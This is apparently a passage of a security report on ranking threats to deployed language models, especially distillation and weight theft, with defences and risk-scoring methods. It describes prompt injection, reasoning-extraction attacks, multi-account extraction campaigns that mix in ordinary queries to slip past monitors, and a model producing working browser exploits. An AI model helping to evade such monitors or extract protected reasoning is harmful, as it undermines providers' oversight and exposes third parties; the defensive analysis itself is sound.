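The strength of this argument depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose owners keep the weights private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's benchmark score and finds the date when a publicly sold closed model first reached it. *Open-weight models* collects estimates of the same gap from Epoch AI, a research group. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the British government's measurements of the gap in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*,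 which is undated, compares models on 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| What the test measured | Open-weight models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 3 |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 6 |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | The most capable at each point | 4 on average |
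| Cyber ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Cyber ability (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open models in general | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Open models in general | 8–10 |

Hector is right about anyone who wants an ordinary support assistant. By Raschka's measure, Kimi matches the best closed model of early September, which is more capable than a returns desk needs. But a company competing to sell the best model wants the months of progress that downloadable models still lack.

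Downloading an open model also involves copying another model more often than Hector suggests. Someone who customises an open model "to behave similarly" to another needs examples of that behaviour, and the other model's answers are the obvious source. If the US agencies are right about Chinese developers, some of the best free models were also built partly by copying.

The argument is weakest for a firm whose value lies in specialised tuning. Suppose an insurer pays experts £10 each to write out 50,000 decisions on claims, then fine-tunes an open-weight model on them. A rival can download the same base model but not the decisions, which cost £500,000. If the insurer's assistant answers claims questions in public, 50,000 replies of 300 tokens would cost about $225 at the illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, and would give the rival the experts' conclusions and perhaps some of their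 reasoning.

More firms may soon resemble this insurer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts wider use of open models for repetitive business tasks and more investment in efficient, domain-specific versions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation saves the most computing power when the copier wants only narrow abilities.

### How quickly a copy loses value

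A copied model should soon be worth little, because newer models quickly match it. Raschka's figures support this for general models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released for anyone to download, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier, at the start of September 2026. A rival that had spent those two months distilling Fable 5.1 would have finished just as an equivalent model became available for free.

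But the original loses value with age too. If a provider expects six months before its rivals catch up, and a copy appears after three, the provider loses half the period in which it could charge extra. Fast ageing therefore makes the loss smaller but also makes it come sooner. If a model loses its value within months, theft is unlikely to take years to hurt its owner.

The copier also has to keep returning to copy newer models. Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models always have to catch up. An owner that failed to protect its last model can still protect the next one. However, the copier can reuse the answers it already collected to train its next student model.

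Specialised tuning probably loses value more slowly than a frontier model does. The insurer's decisions stay useful until its policies or the law change, and a competitor can transfer them to a better base model each year. After a theft, the insurer could plausibly lose sales for much longer than a frontier provider would, although it would lose far less each year.

### How much of a rival's progress comes from copying

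An owner can blame copying only for progress that the rival wouldn't have made anyway. Analysts disagree about how much that is.

The best case that the owner loses little comes from *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that trains on other models' output. The essay argues that the big gains now come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that another model's answers can hinder training at that stage. Copied reasoning helps at the start, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. But a developer can get past this point by generating many answers and keeping the correct ones, which takes more computing power. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. According to the essay, the main bottlenecks are good practice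 tasks and reliable checking, which a developer has to build for itself.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a milder version of the same view. It calls DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, it assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, far more than the 2,000 assumed earlier for a rough cost estimate, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. The open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens in a comparable stage of training, so this much data could improve a model noticeably. Interconnects still doubts that it was crucial, because using the data well is a research problem and a teacher model's answers sometimes make a student model worse.

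Epoch AI's estimate is higher. It guesses that a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could use distillation to make up for several-fold of that disadvantage, but probably not all of it. Epoch calls the evidence patchy overall. Some of it comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch also cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's method, so Epoch treats that saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

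tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, want governments and companies to concentrate on distillation. They call its influence "plausibly significant" and consider it easier to stop than other sources of help, such as smuggled chips and espionage. That is a reason to act on distillation first, and it would hold even if distillation's contribution were fairly modest.

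SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank that takes the threat very seriously, acknowledges that benchmark scores alone can't separate Chinese engineering from copied ability. In *America First*, a newsletter essay, the writer is sure that Moonshot's Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models but doesn't know how anyone would measure how much.

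Both sides accept that copied data gives a rival a cheaper start, but they differ mainly on how well the rival would do without it.

Anthropic's new defences against distillation may provide a better test. In October 2026 the company said early evidence showed they had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If copying matters as much as the US agencies believe, the developers who relied on Claude should fall further behind during 2027, unless they distil another model instead. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't be used for this test, because Moonshot put it on sale eleven days after Anthropic's announcement and must have trained it earlier. Even a wider gap would be hard to interpret, because it could have several causes. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the prospect of a nine-month gap but names export controls and chip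 supply as causes alongside the distillation crackdown.

### A copy can't be recalled

A firm can cancel a fraudulent refund, revoke a stolen key or restore a hijacked account, but nobody can retrieve a copied model, especially after the copier publishes its weights. A leak of customer records is just as permanent, so in this respect theft is only as serious as the worst results of manipulation.

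Because a copy can't be taken back, the owner has to act before a competitor's product shows signs of copying. By then, the competitor already has what it needs. A thief who steals weights gets everything in one file transfer. Distillation takes longer, which gives the owner a chance to limit the loss. SCSP cites Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba collected 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. If they collected at a steady rate, closing their accounts after the first week would have prevented more than four-fifths of those exchanges, though the operators would still have had the rest.

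A permanent loss can still be small. The retailer doesn't need an expensive monitoring system to stop a competitor from learning its tone of voice. The insurer should decide how to protect its tuned model before it opens the assistant to the public, because it can't undo the loss once the model has been copied.

### Practising attacks on a copy

Theft could also lead to the immediate harms that common advice puts first. In Microsoft's guidance for grading reports of AI flaws, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warn that an attacker with a copy of the model can develop new attacks on the original "entirely offline". The owner would not see the failed attempts.

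How much this helps the attacker depends on how often an attack that works on the copy also works on the original. In the public competition described earlier, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.5% of the time, or once in 200 attempts. If prompts perfected on a copy worked on the original one time in ten, the attacker would need about ten visible attempts instead of about 200. The copy would not reduce that number if the prompts worked only one time in 200.

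The experimental evidence is mostly about older and simpler models. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which a copied model shared the original's weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. That work is part of the research on BERT, a small language model that firms used mainly to classify text, so it is weak evidence about an assistant that writes replies and calls tools. Li and colleagues' prompts for prolonging replies transferred poorly between unrelated models. A distilled copy is related to its teacher, so attacks may well transfer better between those two, but how much better is uncertain. An attacker who has stolen the weights doesn't face this uncertainty, because they are practising on the same model.

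Many attackers do not need a stolen copy because they can rent or download the model. A copy also would not reveal gaps in the deployer's permission checks, such as the gap that allowed the Instagram takeovers.

Offline practice is most dangerous when the model itself is used to block abuse, as a spam filter is. If the insurer uses a private model to detect fraudulent claims, a fraudster could use a copy to practise getting false claims past it, and the insurer could be losing money within days.

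Marshall and colleagues note that an attacker who has recreated a model can also draw inferences about its training data. According to Zhao and colleagues, language models are especially likely to memorise rare or unusually formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Someone with stolen weights can search for such details with no usage limits and no log for the owner to inspect. A distilled copy should hold much less of this data, because it has learned only from the original's answers. A firm that fine-tuned a model on customers' conversations should therefore treat a theft of its weights as a possible data breach as well as a loss of intellectual property.

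### Harm to people who have no stake in the model

Some of the harm from copying is not a financial loss to the owner. In its first disclosure, Anthropic argued that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop biological weapons or attack computer systems. In October it gave the example of Zhipu, also called Z.ai, which it says distilled the cyber abilities of leading American models.

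The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. The model was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. Epoch AI then tested the model's successor, GLM-5.3, on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victims of a real attack would be people browsing the web, who have no contract with either Z.ai or the companies it allegedly copied.

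These tests don't show that distillation removed the safeguards. A student model can learn to refuse dangerous requests if its developer keeps refusals in the training data, and a developer who never copied anyone can release a model that refuses nothing. Distillation probably makes the dangerous abilities available sooner, but how much sooner depends on its share of Chinese progress, which is still disputed.

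For a frontier provider or a government, this is still a substantial reason to rank theft higher than the provider's own losses would justify. It hardly applies to the retailer, because a copy of an assistant that explains how to return a product endangers nobody, and anyone who wants to misuse the underlying model can already get it.

### What an owner could recover in court

The owner's most direct claim is for breach of contract, because providers' terms forbid using their services to train competing models. But the owner has to identify someone who accepted those terms, which is hard when copiers buy through resellers. A judgment against a foreign company may also be hard to collect. The owner would also have to prove its loss, which is difficult when specialists can't agree on how much distillation contributes to a competing model.

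Trade secret law protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It suits stolen weights well but ordinary answers poorly, because the owner gives answers to anyone who pays, and US federal law allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering. The owner has a stronger claim over hidden reasoning traces, because it withholds them and a copier has to get around a barrier to obtain them.

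Copyright looks the least promising. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a model's answers often won't qualify. Providers' terms also commonly give customers whatever rights exist in the output.

Interconnects wrote in February 2026 that terms of service had for years banned distillation for competitive purposes, yet no smaller model builder had faced action over it. That doesn't rule out later lawsuits, private settlements or claims against larger companies. But an owner estimating its losses should assume it will recover nothing unless its lawyers can cite an award in a similar case. The insurer might have a better chance of recovering its losses than Anthropic if the insurer has kept its access logs and the copier is a local competitor with assets a court can reach.

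### Who benefits from calling distillation a security threat

Providers gain commercially if governments treat distillation as a security problem. A ban on using Claude to develop competing models applies to careful and reckless competitors alike, so it protects Anthropic's market position whether or not it makes anyone safer. The safety concern may still be sincere. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away, though a company protecting its future sales might make the same choice.

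Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models. But the developers of those models chose to publish them, and SCSP objects to unauthorised, systematic extraction through deception.

Critics reply that the providers' own models depend on other people's work. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* describes Western laboratories as "distilling from humans", because they pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Those experts agreed to the work, but most of the writers whose books and web pages went into pre-training neither agreed nor were paid. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

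## Which defences cover more than one threat, and what do they cost?

A firm that ranks manipulation first, outages second and copying third doesn't have to add defences in that order. It could sensibly start by limiting how much text each customer can request, which may take a day to set up and helps a little with all three threats. Having staff approve large refunds helps only with manipulation, and takes up their time for as long as the assistant runs.

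These are rough ratings of eight common controls:

| Control | Manipulation | Outages and runaway bills | Copying through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Some: the firm can ban repeat offenders | Some: throwaway accounts are harder to open | Some: resellers can get round them |
| Token-based quotas | Slight: fewer repeat attempts | Strong against one heavy user, weak against many | Slight: a campaign can use many accounts |
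| Spending caps | None | Strong on bills, but can cause an outage | Slight: copying may cost too little to reach the cap |
| Narrow tool permissions | Strong: less damage per success | Some: fewer tools to call in a loop | None |
| Human approval | Strong for a few large actions | None, and may add a queue | None |
| Output checks | Some: can stop leaked data and bad links | None, and add to running costs | Some: can stop leaked reasoning, not ordinary answers |
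| Hidden or summarised reasoning | Can make it harder to spot | Can make loops harder to spot | Some: each answer teaches a student model less |
| Monitoring across accounts | Some: can connect the parts of a split attack | Some: can reveal a coordinated flood | Some: can reveal a campaign |

The last column leaves out weight theft, which requires different controls. CNAS points out that American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and insider-threat programmes to protect their weights, and that distillation bypasses these defences. An owner worried about both weight theft and distillation has to pay for two sets of controls.

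### Quotas and spending caps

OWASP recommends a quota for each source of requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If the retailer allows each customer 50,000 output tokens a day, at the illustrative price of $15 per million, each account can cost it at most 75 cents a day.

The same quota is much less effective against copying. A competitor who wants 20,000 replies of 300 tokens needs six million tokens, which one account could collect in 120 days or 120 accounts in one day. A campaign with 24,000 accounts, like the ones against Claude, could collect 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens in under four weeks without any account exceeding the quota.

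A tighter quota slows both model theft and manipulation. At 5,000 tokens a day, each account gets about 16 replies, so the competitor needs 1,200 accounts to finish in a day. Someone who needed 139 manipulation attempts for an even chance of success would take nine days to make them. But an honest customer with a complicated warranty claim might also run out of replies.

A spending cap probably wouldn't stop the copying, because the competitor's 20,000 replies cost the retailer $90, well within a budget of $500 a day. The cap is still worth having in case keys are stolen, as long as the provider enforces it on the account, where a thief can't bypass it.

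### Permissions, approval and output checks

In its 2026 advice on prompt injection, OWASP recommends assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and where its output may go. That means giving the model fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. OWASP also suggests running the model in a sandbox that limits its access to networks and internal services, to make it harder for an attacker to send data out.

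These restrictions don't protect against copying, because a distiller wants the model's answers. A competitor would collect responses such as a polite explanation of the returns policy, which the model can write without tools.

Human approval takes a lot of staff time if a firm requires it for every action. If the retailer's assistant proposes 200 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to check, staff spend nearly seven hours a day checking them. If only the one in ten refunds above the £30 limit needs approval, checking takes 40 minutes a day. An attacker could still fill the queue with bogus claims, and tired staff may approve requests without reading them.

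An output check examines a reply or a tool request before it leaves the system. It can block output that contains another customer's address or a link to an unfamiliar site, but a false statement about the returns policy is harder to catch because it looks like a true one. Providers use similar checks to protect a model's hidden reasoning. O'Shei describes OpenAI classifiers that scan for it in the text a model sends to its tools. Neither check can stop a distiller from keeping an ordinary, correct answer.

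### Finding one attacker behind many accounts

Identity checks make it harder to hold many accounts. AI News reports that Anthropic advises stronger verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which are common routes for abuse. Honest students and new companies must then wait longer or show more documents. A retailer would lose sales if it made every visitor log in before asking about delivery times, but it can reasonably require a login before the assistant looks up an order.

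When identity checks fail, the provider can still compare what different accounts ask. Khilar (2026) tested this in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* by adding 50 simulated copying accounts, each sending a normal number of questions, to real chatbot conversations. Monitoring one account at a time caught almost nothing. Monitoring for groups of accounts with unusually similar interests caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. When campaigns mixed in ordinary questions, the best detector caught them in 50–96% of weeks.

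Campaigns that escaped every detector taught the student model at most 42% of what an easily detected campaign did. Monitoring can therefore reduce the value of copying even when it doesn't catch the copier.

These results don't carry over easily to a large provider. In Khilar's tests, copiers made up 14–50% of the accounts under observation, whereas 50 copiers among 100,000 customers would be 0.05%. Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or less. The method works better after other evidence has identified some of the copiers. When Khilar assumed that payment or network records had already exposed 30% of a campaign's accounts, and that the monitor knew the campaign's size, the method found nearly all the rest.

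Ordinary customers also behave alike. In one test, a group ran a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts and set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as actual distillation did. A company comparing models before it buys one would look much the same. At the retailer, a failed delivery run could send hundreds of customers to the assistant with nearly identical questions.

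False-alarm rates from a single set of tests call for some caution. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.3% for a test that statistically compares incoming questions with normal traffic. When Khilar applied a test of this type to real weekly traffic, the rate was 11.6%. Normal traffic changes from week to week, and a monitor can flag the change as an attack.

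Cross-account monitoring is easier to justify because it also helps with misuse other than copying. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes attackers who divide a harmful task among several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. Its monitor groups related conversations and uses a language model to examine any group that becomes suspicious. A retailer could use the same idea on a smaller scale to notice twenty new accounts claiming refunds for the same broken kettle.

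### Protecting the reasoning

The newest defences against copying focus on reasoning traces, which are more useful for training a student model than answers alone. Anthropic described its measures in October 2026, and 许 divides them into three layers.

Anthropic first restricted access. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier context of a conversation with its newest models, and only the organisation that requested a piece of Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning can reuse it. Anthropic then added classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Finally, to deter repeated attempts, it lowered usage limits for persistent offenders and, on 24 September, resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with false-positive rates below 0.1%. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began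 an attack.

Charging for failed attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying. O’Shei reports that on OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate for extracting protected reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per trace instead of about two. If every attempt cost a cent, the price of one trace would rise from about two cents to $5. If failed attempts were free, the extra attempts would only take the attacker more time. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* likewise describes layered defences that combine model training and safeguards with detection and enforcement.

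Anthropic's early figure for its measures is a fall of around 90 to 99% in harvested data. This is based on a count of reasoning tokens, which Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". A distiller who used to extract a billion reasoning tokens would now get between 10 million and 100 million.

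A fall that large doesn't mean copies are 90% worse, because distillers can still train on summaries and final answers, and Javaheri and colleagues found that further training can make up for much of the missing reasoning. Anthropic also can't count tokens taken by distillers it hasn't recognised. A better test would compare student models trained on data collected before and after the change, with the same further training for each.

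### What honest customers and the provider pay

Anthropic acknowledges that restricting access to reasoning forced some developers to update their software, and that its classifiers occasionally block legitimate requests. Customers now pay for those blocked requests too.

Because copying attempts are rare, nearly half of the requests a classifier blocks could come from honest customers, even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches all of them. Out of a million requests, it would block 1,000 attempts and up to 999 honest requests. A retailer with 10,000 requests a day would have at most ten honest requests blocked daily, which is tolerable if the assistant can try again or pass the customer to a person.

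Hiding the reasoning protects the provider's model, but it also removes the early warning that O'Shei wants customers to keep, which can weaken their defence against manipulation and runaway loops. A manipulated assistant might write in its reasoning that it is about to follow an instruction from a product review. If the retailer sees only a summary, it may not find out until the refund has gone through.

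The largest cost Anthropic admits to is lost revenue. It turned away business involving trillions of tokens, and each trillion output tokens would bring in $15 million at the illustrative price. 许 reports Anthropic's view that the industry's incentives discourage defence, because defence is expensive and distillers are paying customers. If only one provider bears these costs, a distiller can move to a rival with weaker protection.

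### Giving suspected copiers worse answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three actions to American AI companies. The companies should look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. They should share information with other providers, cloud platforms and resellers, since a campaign may use several at once. They should also "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data.

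The third recommendation has a sensible motive. A distiller notices a block at once, and the agencies say some campaigns automatically switch to another route. Altered answers could instead keep the distiller paying for data that makes its student model worse.

*The Distillation Game* finds that usefulness conflicts with protection, because the outputs that help customers can also help a student model learn. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) examined a method that changes the original model's choice of words to make its answers worse for training. On school-level maths problems, the method cut the student's accuracy by about 40%, but also cut the original's by 20%. If the retailer's assistant got 95 out of 100 refund questions right, a similar drop would leave about 75.

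The altered text can look mostly normal. A talk on the same method, *Antidistillation Sampling*, showed maths solutions that were sensible apart from occasional oddities, such as computer codes in a question about schoolchildren's money. When the original model still solved 80% of the problems, these answers reduced the student model's accuracy from 62% to about 45%.

A determined copier can recover some of that loss. Libon and colleagues found that simple cleaning of the collected answers produced noticeably better student models without extra queries. They warn that testing a defence only against a passive copier creates false confidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers use sophisticated checks on answer quality to detect countermeasures. An honest retailer probably has no such checks, so it could be the last to notice a countermeasure.

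The provider might suspect the retailer of distillation because the retailer's assistant sends thousands of similar questions from one account, or because a distiller really is collecting answers through its chat window. In either case, every customer of the retailer could get worse answers. If a customer relied on a false statement about refunds, the reasoning in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* suggests that the retailer would owe the money, even though the provider had caused the error deliberately.

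Blocking an account is much fairer to someone wrongly suspected than secretly altering the answers they receive, because they know about the block and can complain. If providers secretly alter answers at all, they should do so only for accounts that other evidence, such as false identities or shared payment details, has shown to be fraudulent. Similar questions alone are too weak a reason to tamper with a service that someone has paid for.

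### What a deployer can do and what only its provider can

A deployer that rents its model controls its tools, approval rules and output checks, and can set a quota for each of its customers. It can also log each customer's requests separately. If the provider suspects copying, the deployer can then identify and block the person responsible without losing the whole assistant.

Only the provider can hide the model's reasoning, change how the API handles it, or compare the retailer's traffic with that of other customers. The retailer can ask whether the provider ever alters answers when it suspects misuse, whether it tells the customer when it does, and how quickly a person reviews a mistaken block. It is much better to settle these points in the contract than during a dispute.

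The retailer can also check the model's answers. Suppose it asks the same 200 questions every week and normally gets 190 correct answers. A fall to 150 would be obvious, but a fall to 186 could easily be chance, so the check would catch serious damage and probably miss a subtle alteration.

Researchers are developing more sensitive tests for a related problem, in which a provider secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for differences in settings that affect all the answers, then counts those that still look unusual. It might also detect heavily altered answers, but its developers designed it to find substitute models.

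A firm that owns its model also has to do the provider's part. The insurer with 50,000 expert decisions to protect can't make its claims answers vague, because policyholders need the explanations. But it can require policyholders to log in and limit each to 20 claims questions a month. A competitor would then need 2,500 policyholder accounts to collect 50,000 replies in a month, and few honest customers would notice the limit.

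## How does a firm work out its own order?

The insurer that limits its policyholders' questions has already decided that preventing copying is worth some effort. To decide how much, it has to compare copying with its other threats on a single scale. Security teams usually use severity scores for this, but the common ones don't account for lost sales or when a loss occurs. An estimate in money can include both, though its probabilities are often little better than guesses.

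### Scores for single flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The US vulnerability database run by NIST labels a score of 4.0 or more Medium, 7.0 or more High, and 9.0 or more Critical. The basic score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, the first part is:

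Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each of the last four terms is a fixed number that stands for a grade. If anyone can easily exploit a flaw over the internet, without an account or help from the victim, the result is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible value.

The CVSS formula has no term for how often attacks happen or what they cost. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, warns in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* recommends adding metrics for current threats and for the firm's own set-up. With these, an insurer can record that its model's confidentiality matters a great deal, but not that a copy would cost it sales for three years.

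DREAD is an older method that rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, each on a scale up to 10. It's simple to apply, and "damage" could include lost sales. But two assessors can easily give the same attack different scores, and the method doesn't account for when the damage will occur or who will bear it.

Neither method distinguishes very well between attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks, including eight prompt injections and eight model extractions, with CVSS, DREAD and two other methods. The scores varied very little between attacks.

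Some of that sameness may come from the scoring method. Three language models graded every attack, and the researchers averaged the grades, rounded them and checked the reasoning. Averaging and rounding both tend to remove differences. To test the method, the researchers had the models grade nine known software flaws, and the CVSS grades fully matched the official ones for seven. But the official grades were already public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

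### Scores designed for AI

OWASP has developed a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 starts with the CVSS score of a flaw and adds an amount for what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include autonomy, access to tools, and memory that lasts between sessions. Each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.

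Suppose the retailer's refund assistant has a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0. The assistant issues refunds without approval and takes instructions in ordinary language, so it scores 1 on each of those factors. It scores 0.5 on five others, including tools, because the payment software limits refunds to £30. The factors total 4.5. With a working demonstration, the uplift is 5 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 2.18, and the final score is 7.2, or High.

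If the retailer removed the £30 limit, the tools factor might rise to 1 and the score to 7.4, which is still High. OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent, but in the earlier example of five successful manipulations a year, removing the limit raised the loss from £150 to £4,000. An assessor might also raise the CVSS score to account for the larger refunds, but the agent factors alone hardly reflect the change.

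The mitigation factor makes a much bigger difference. It is 1 for weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Partial controls would reduce the retailer's score from 7.2 to 6.0, which is Medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 floor as provisional, because its designers agreed on it and expect to adjust it as firms report results. OWASP also warns against averaging AIVSS scores, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

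An earlier draft of OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* multiplied nine AI-specific ratings together. A single rating of zero would have reduced that part of the score to zero, and nine middling ratings of 0.5 would have produced about 0.002. The current version avoids this problem by adding its factors, but model theft is not among the ten core risks it covers.

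Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest assessing a whole deployment instead of one flaw:

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

Here R is the risk. E is exposure, meaning how many users, documents and tools can reach the system. F is how feasible the attack is, given the knowledge, access and money it requires. I is the impact, D is the maturity of the defences, and O is observability, or how well the firm could reconstruct an incident.

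The formula is effectively a checklist, because the survey doesn't define the function *f* or weight the terms. Two firms could agree on all five terms and still calculate different risks. Impact covers legal and reputational consequences as well as the usual security ones, so a firm could include lost sales. The survey's own priorities leave them out in the most relevant case, a model fine-tuned for a specialist field. It rates this case medium to high because of the private data used in tuning and because tuning may weaken the model's safety, but doesn't mention a competitor copying the model.

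### Scoring a whole path of attack

Real attacks often take several steps, which a score for a single flaw doesn't capture. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) adapt CVSS to score whole attack paths. They draw a tree of the ways someone attacking a healthcare assistant could reach a goal, then score each path through it. The three goals are interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and cutting off access to those records.

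Ordinary CVSS gives each flaw both an exploitability score and an impact score. Nagaraja and Bahsi score exploitability at each step, using the grades of similar published flaws, and add impact only once, at the goal. This prevents a stolen password, for example, from counting as damage both on its own and as part of the leak it makes possible. The tree uses the score of the easiest method when the attacker has a choice of methods, and that of the hardest stage when the attacker must complete several.

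For prompt injection, the attacker first needs control of what reaches the model. The easiest way to get that control scores 3.89. Delivering the malicious prompt also scores 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89. Adding 3.60 for a high impact on integrity gives 7.49, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

Nearly every other path also scores 7.5, including resource exhaustion and model tampering (which includes model extraction). Flooding the assistant with prompts scores 6.5. A firm that ranked manipulation, outages and theft by these scores would find them mostly tied.

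Nagaraja and Bahsi expected their trees to distinguish between attacks better than the isolated scores that Mansour Bahar and Wazan had criticised. They acknowledge that their scores clustered, partly because they selected serious attacks that anyone on the internet could attempt and assumed no defences. They also acknowledge that CVSS 3.1 cannot properly represent runaway costs or endless tool calls. They consider the scores mainly useful for comparing a path before and after the firm adds a control.

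Making prompts harder to exploit lowers the injection score from 7.5 to 5.9, and hardening every way into the prompt channel lowers it to 5.3. Adding human approval to the second option leaves the score at 5.3, although approval might well prevent a dangerous change to someone's treatment.

Scoring a path by its hardest stage also misrepresents likelihood. If an attacker must complete two stages and has an independent 50% chance at each, the chance of completing both is 25%, but the method would score this path the same as one with a single such stage. Another rule estimates the final step's complexity by majority vote among the steps that could lead to it. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe counting a tie as high complexity as conservative, but high complexity makes the attack look less likely.

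The method is particularly unsuited to model theft. None of the three goals covers an owner's lost sales, so the 7.5 for model tampering measures harm to medical advice. Monitoring detects attacks but doesn't make any single attempt harder, so a path's score would stay the same even if the provider detected distillation and closed the accounts within a day.

### Turning the threats into money

Annualised loss expectancy is the expected number of events a year multiplied by the loss from each. If a retailer expects 12 successful manipulations a year at $20,000 each, its annualised loss expectancy is $240,000. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) builds on FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a widely used method that also combines the frequency of loss events with their cost.

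A copied model can cause losses for several years, so the firm has to convert later losses into today's money. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss of $100 a year from now is equivalent to $90.91 today, because the firm could invest $90.91 at 10% and have $100 when the loss arrives. The expected loss from theft is then:

Expected loss = p × [L₁/(1 + r) + L₂/(1 + r)² + L₃/(1 + r)³ + …]

Here *p* is the chance that someone copies the model this year, L₁ is the loss one year later, L₂ is the loss two years later, and *r* is the discount rate.

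The firm should count each copy once. If a competitor copied the model last year, last year's estimate already includes this year's lost sales, and only a new copy adds to the total. The firm should also count only the sales it loses because of the copy, not those it would have lost to cheaper rivals anyway.

### Three invented firms

The figures below are illustrative and use a discount rate of 10%. The first firm is a retailer that rents its model. The second sells legal software built on a model it has tuned itself, and the third develops and sells a frontier model.

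| Expected loss a year | Retailer | Legal-software firm | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | $240,000 | $240,000 | $20 million |
| Outages and runaway bills | $90,000 | $150,000 | $15 million |
| Theft | $4,000 | $124,000 | $139 million |

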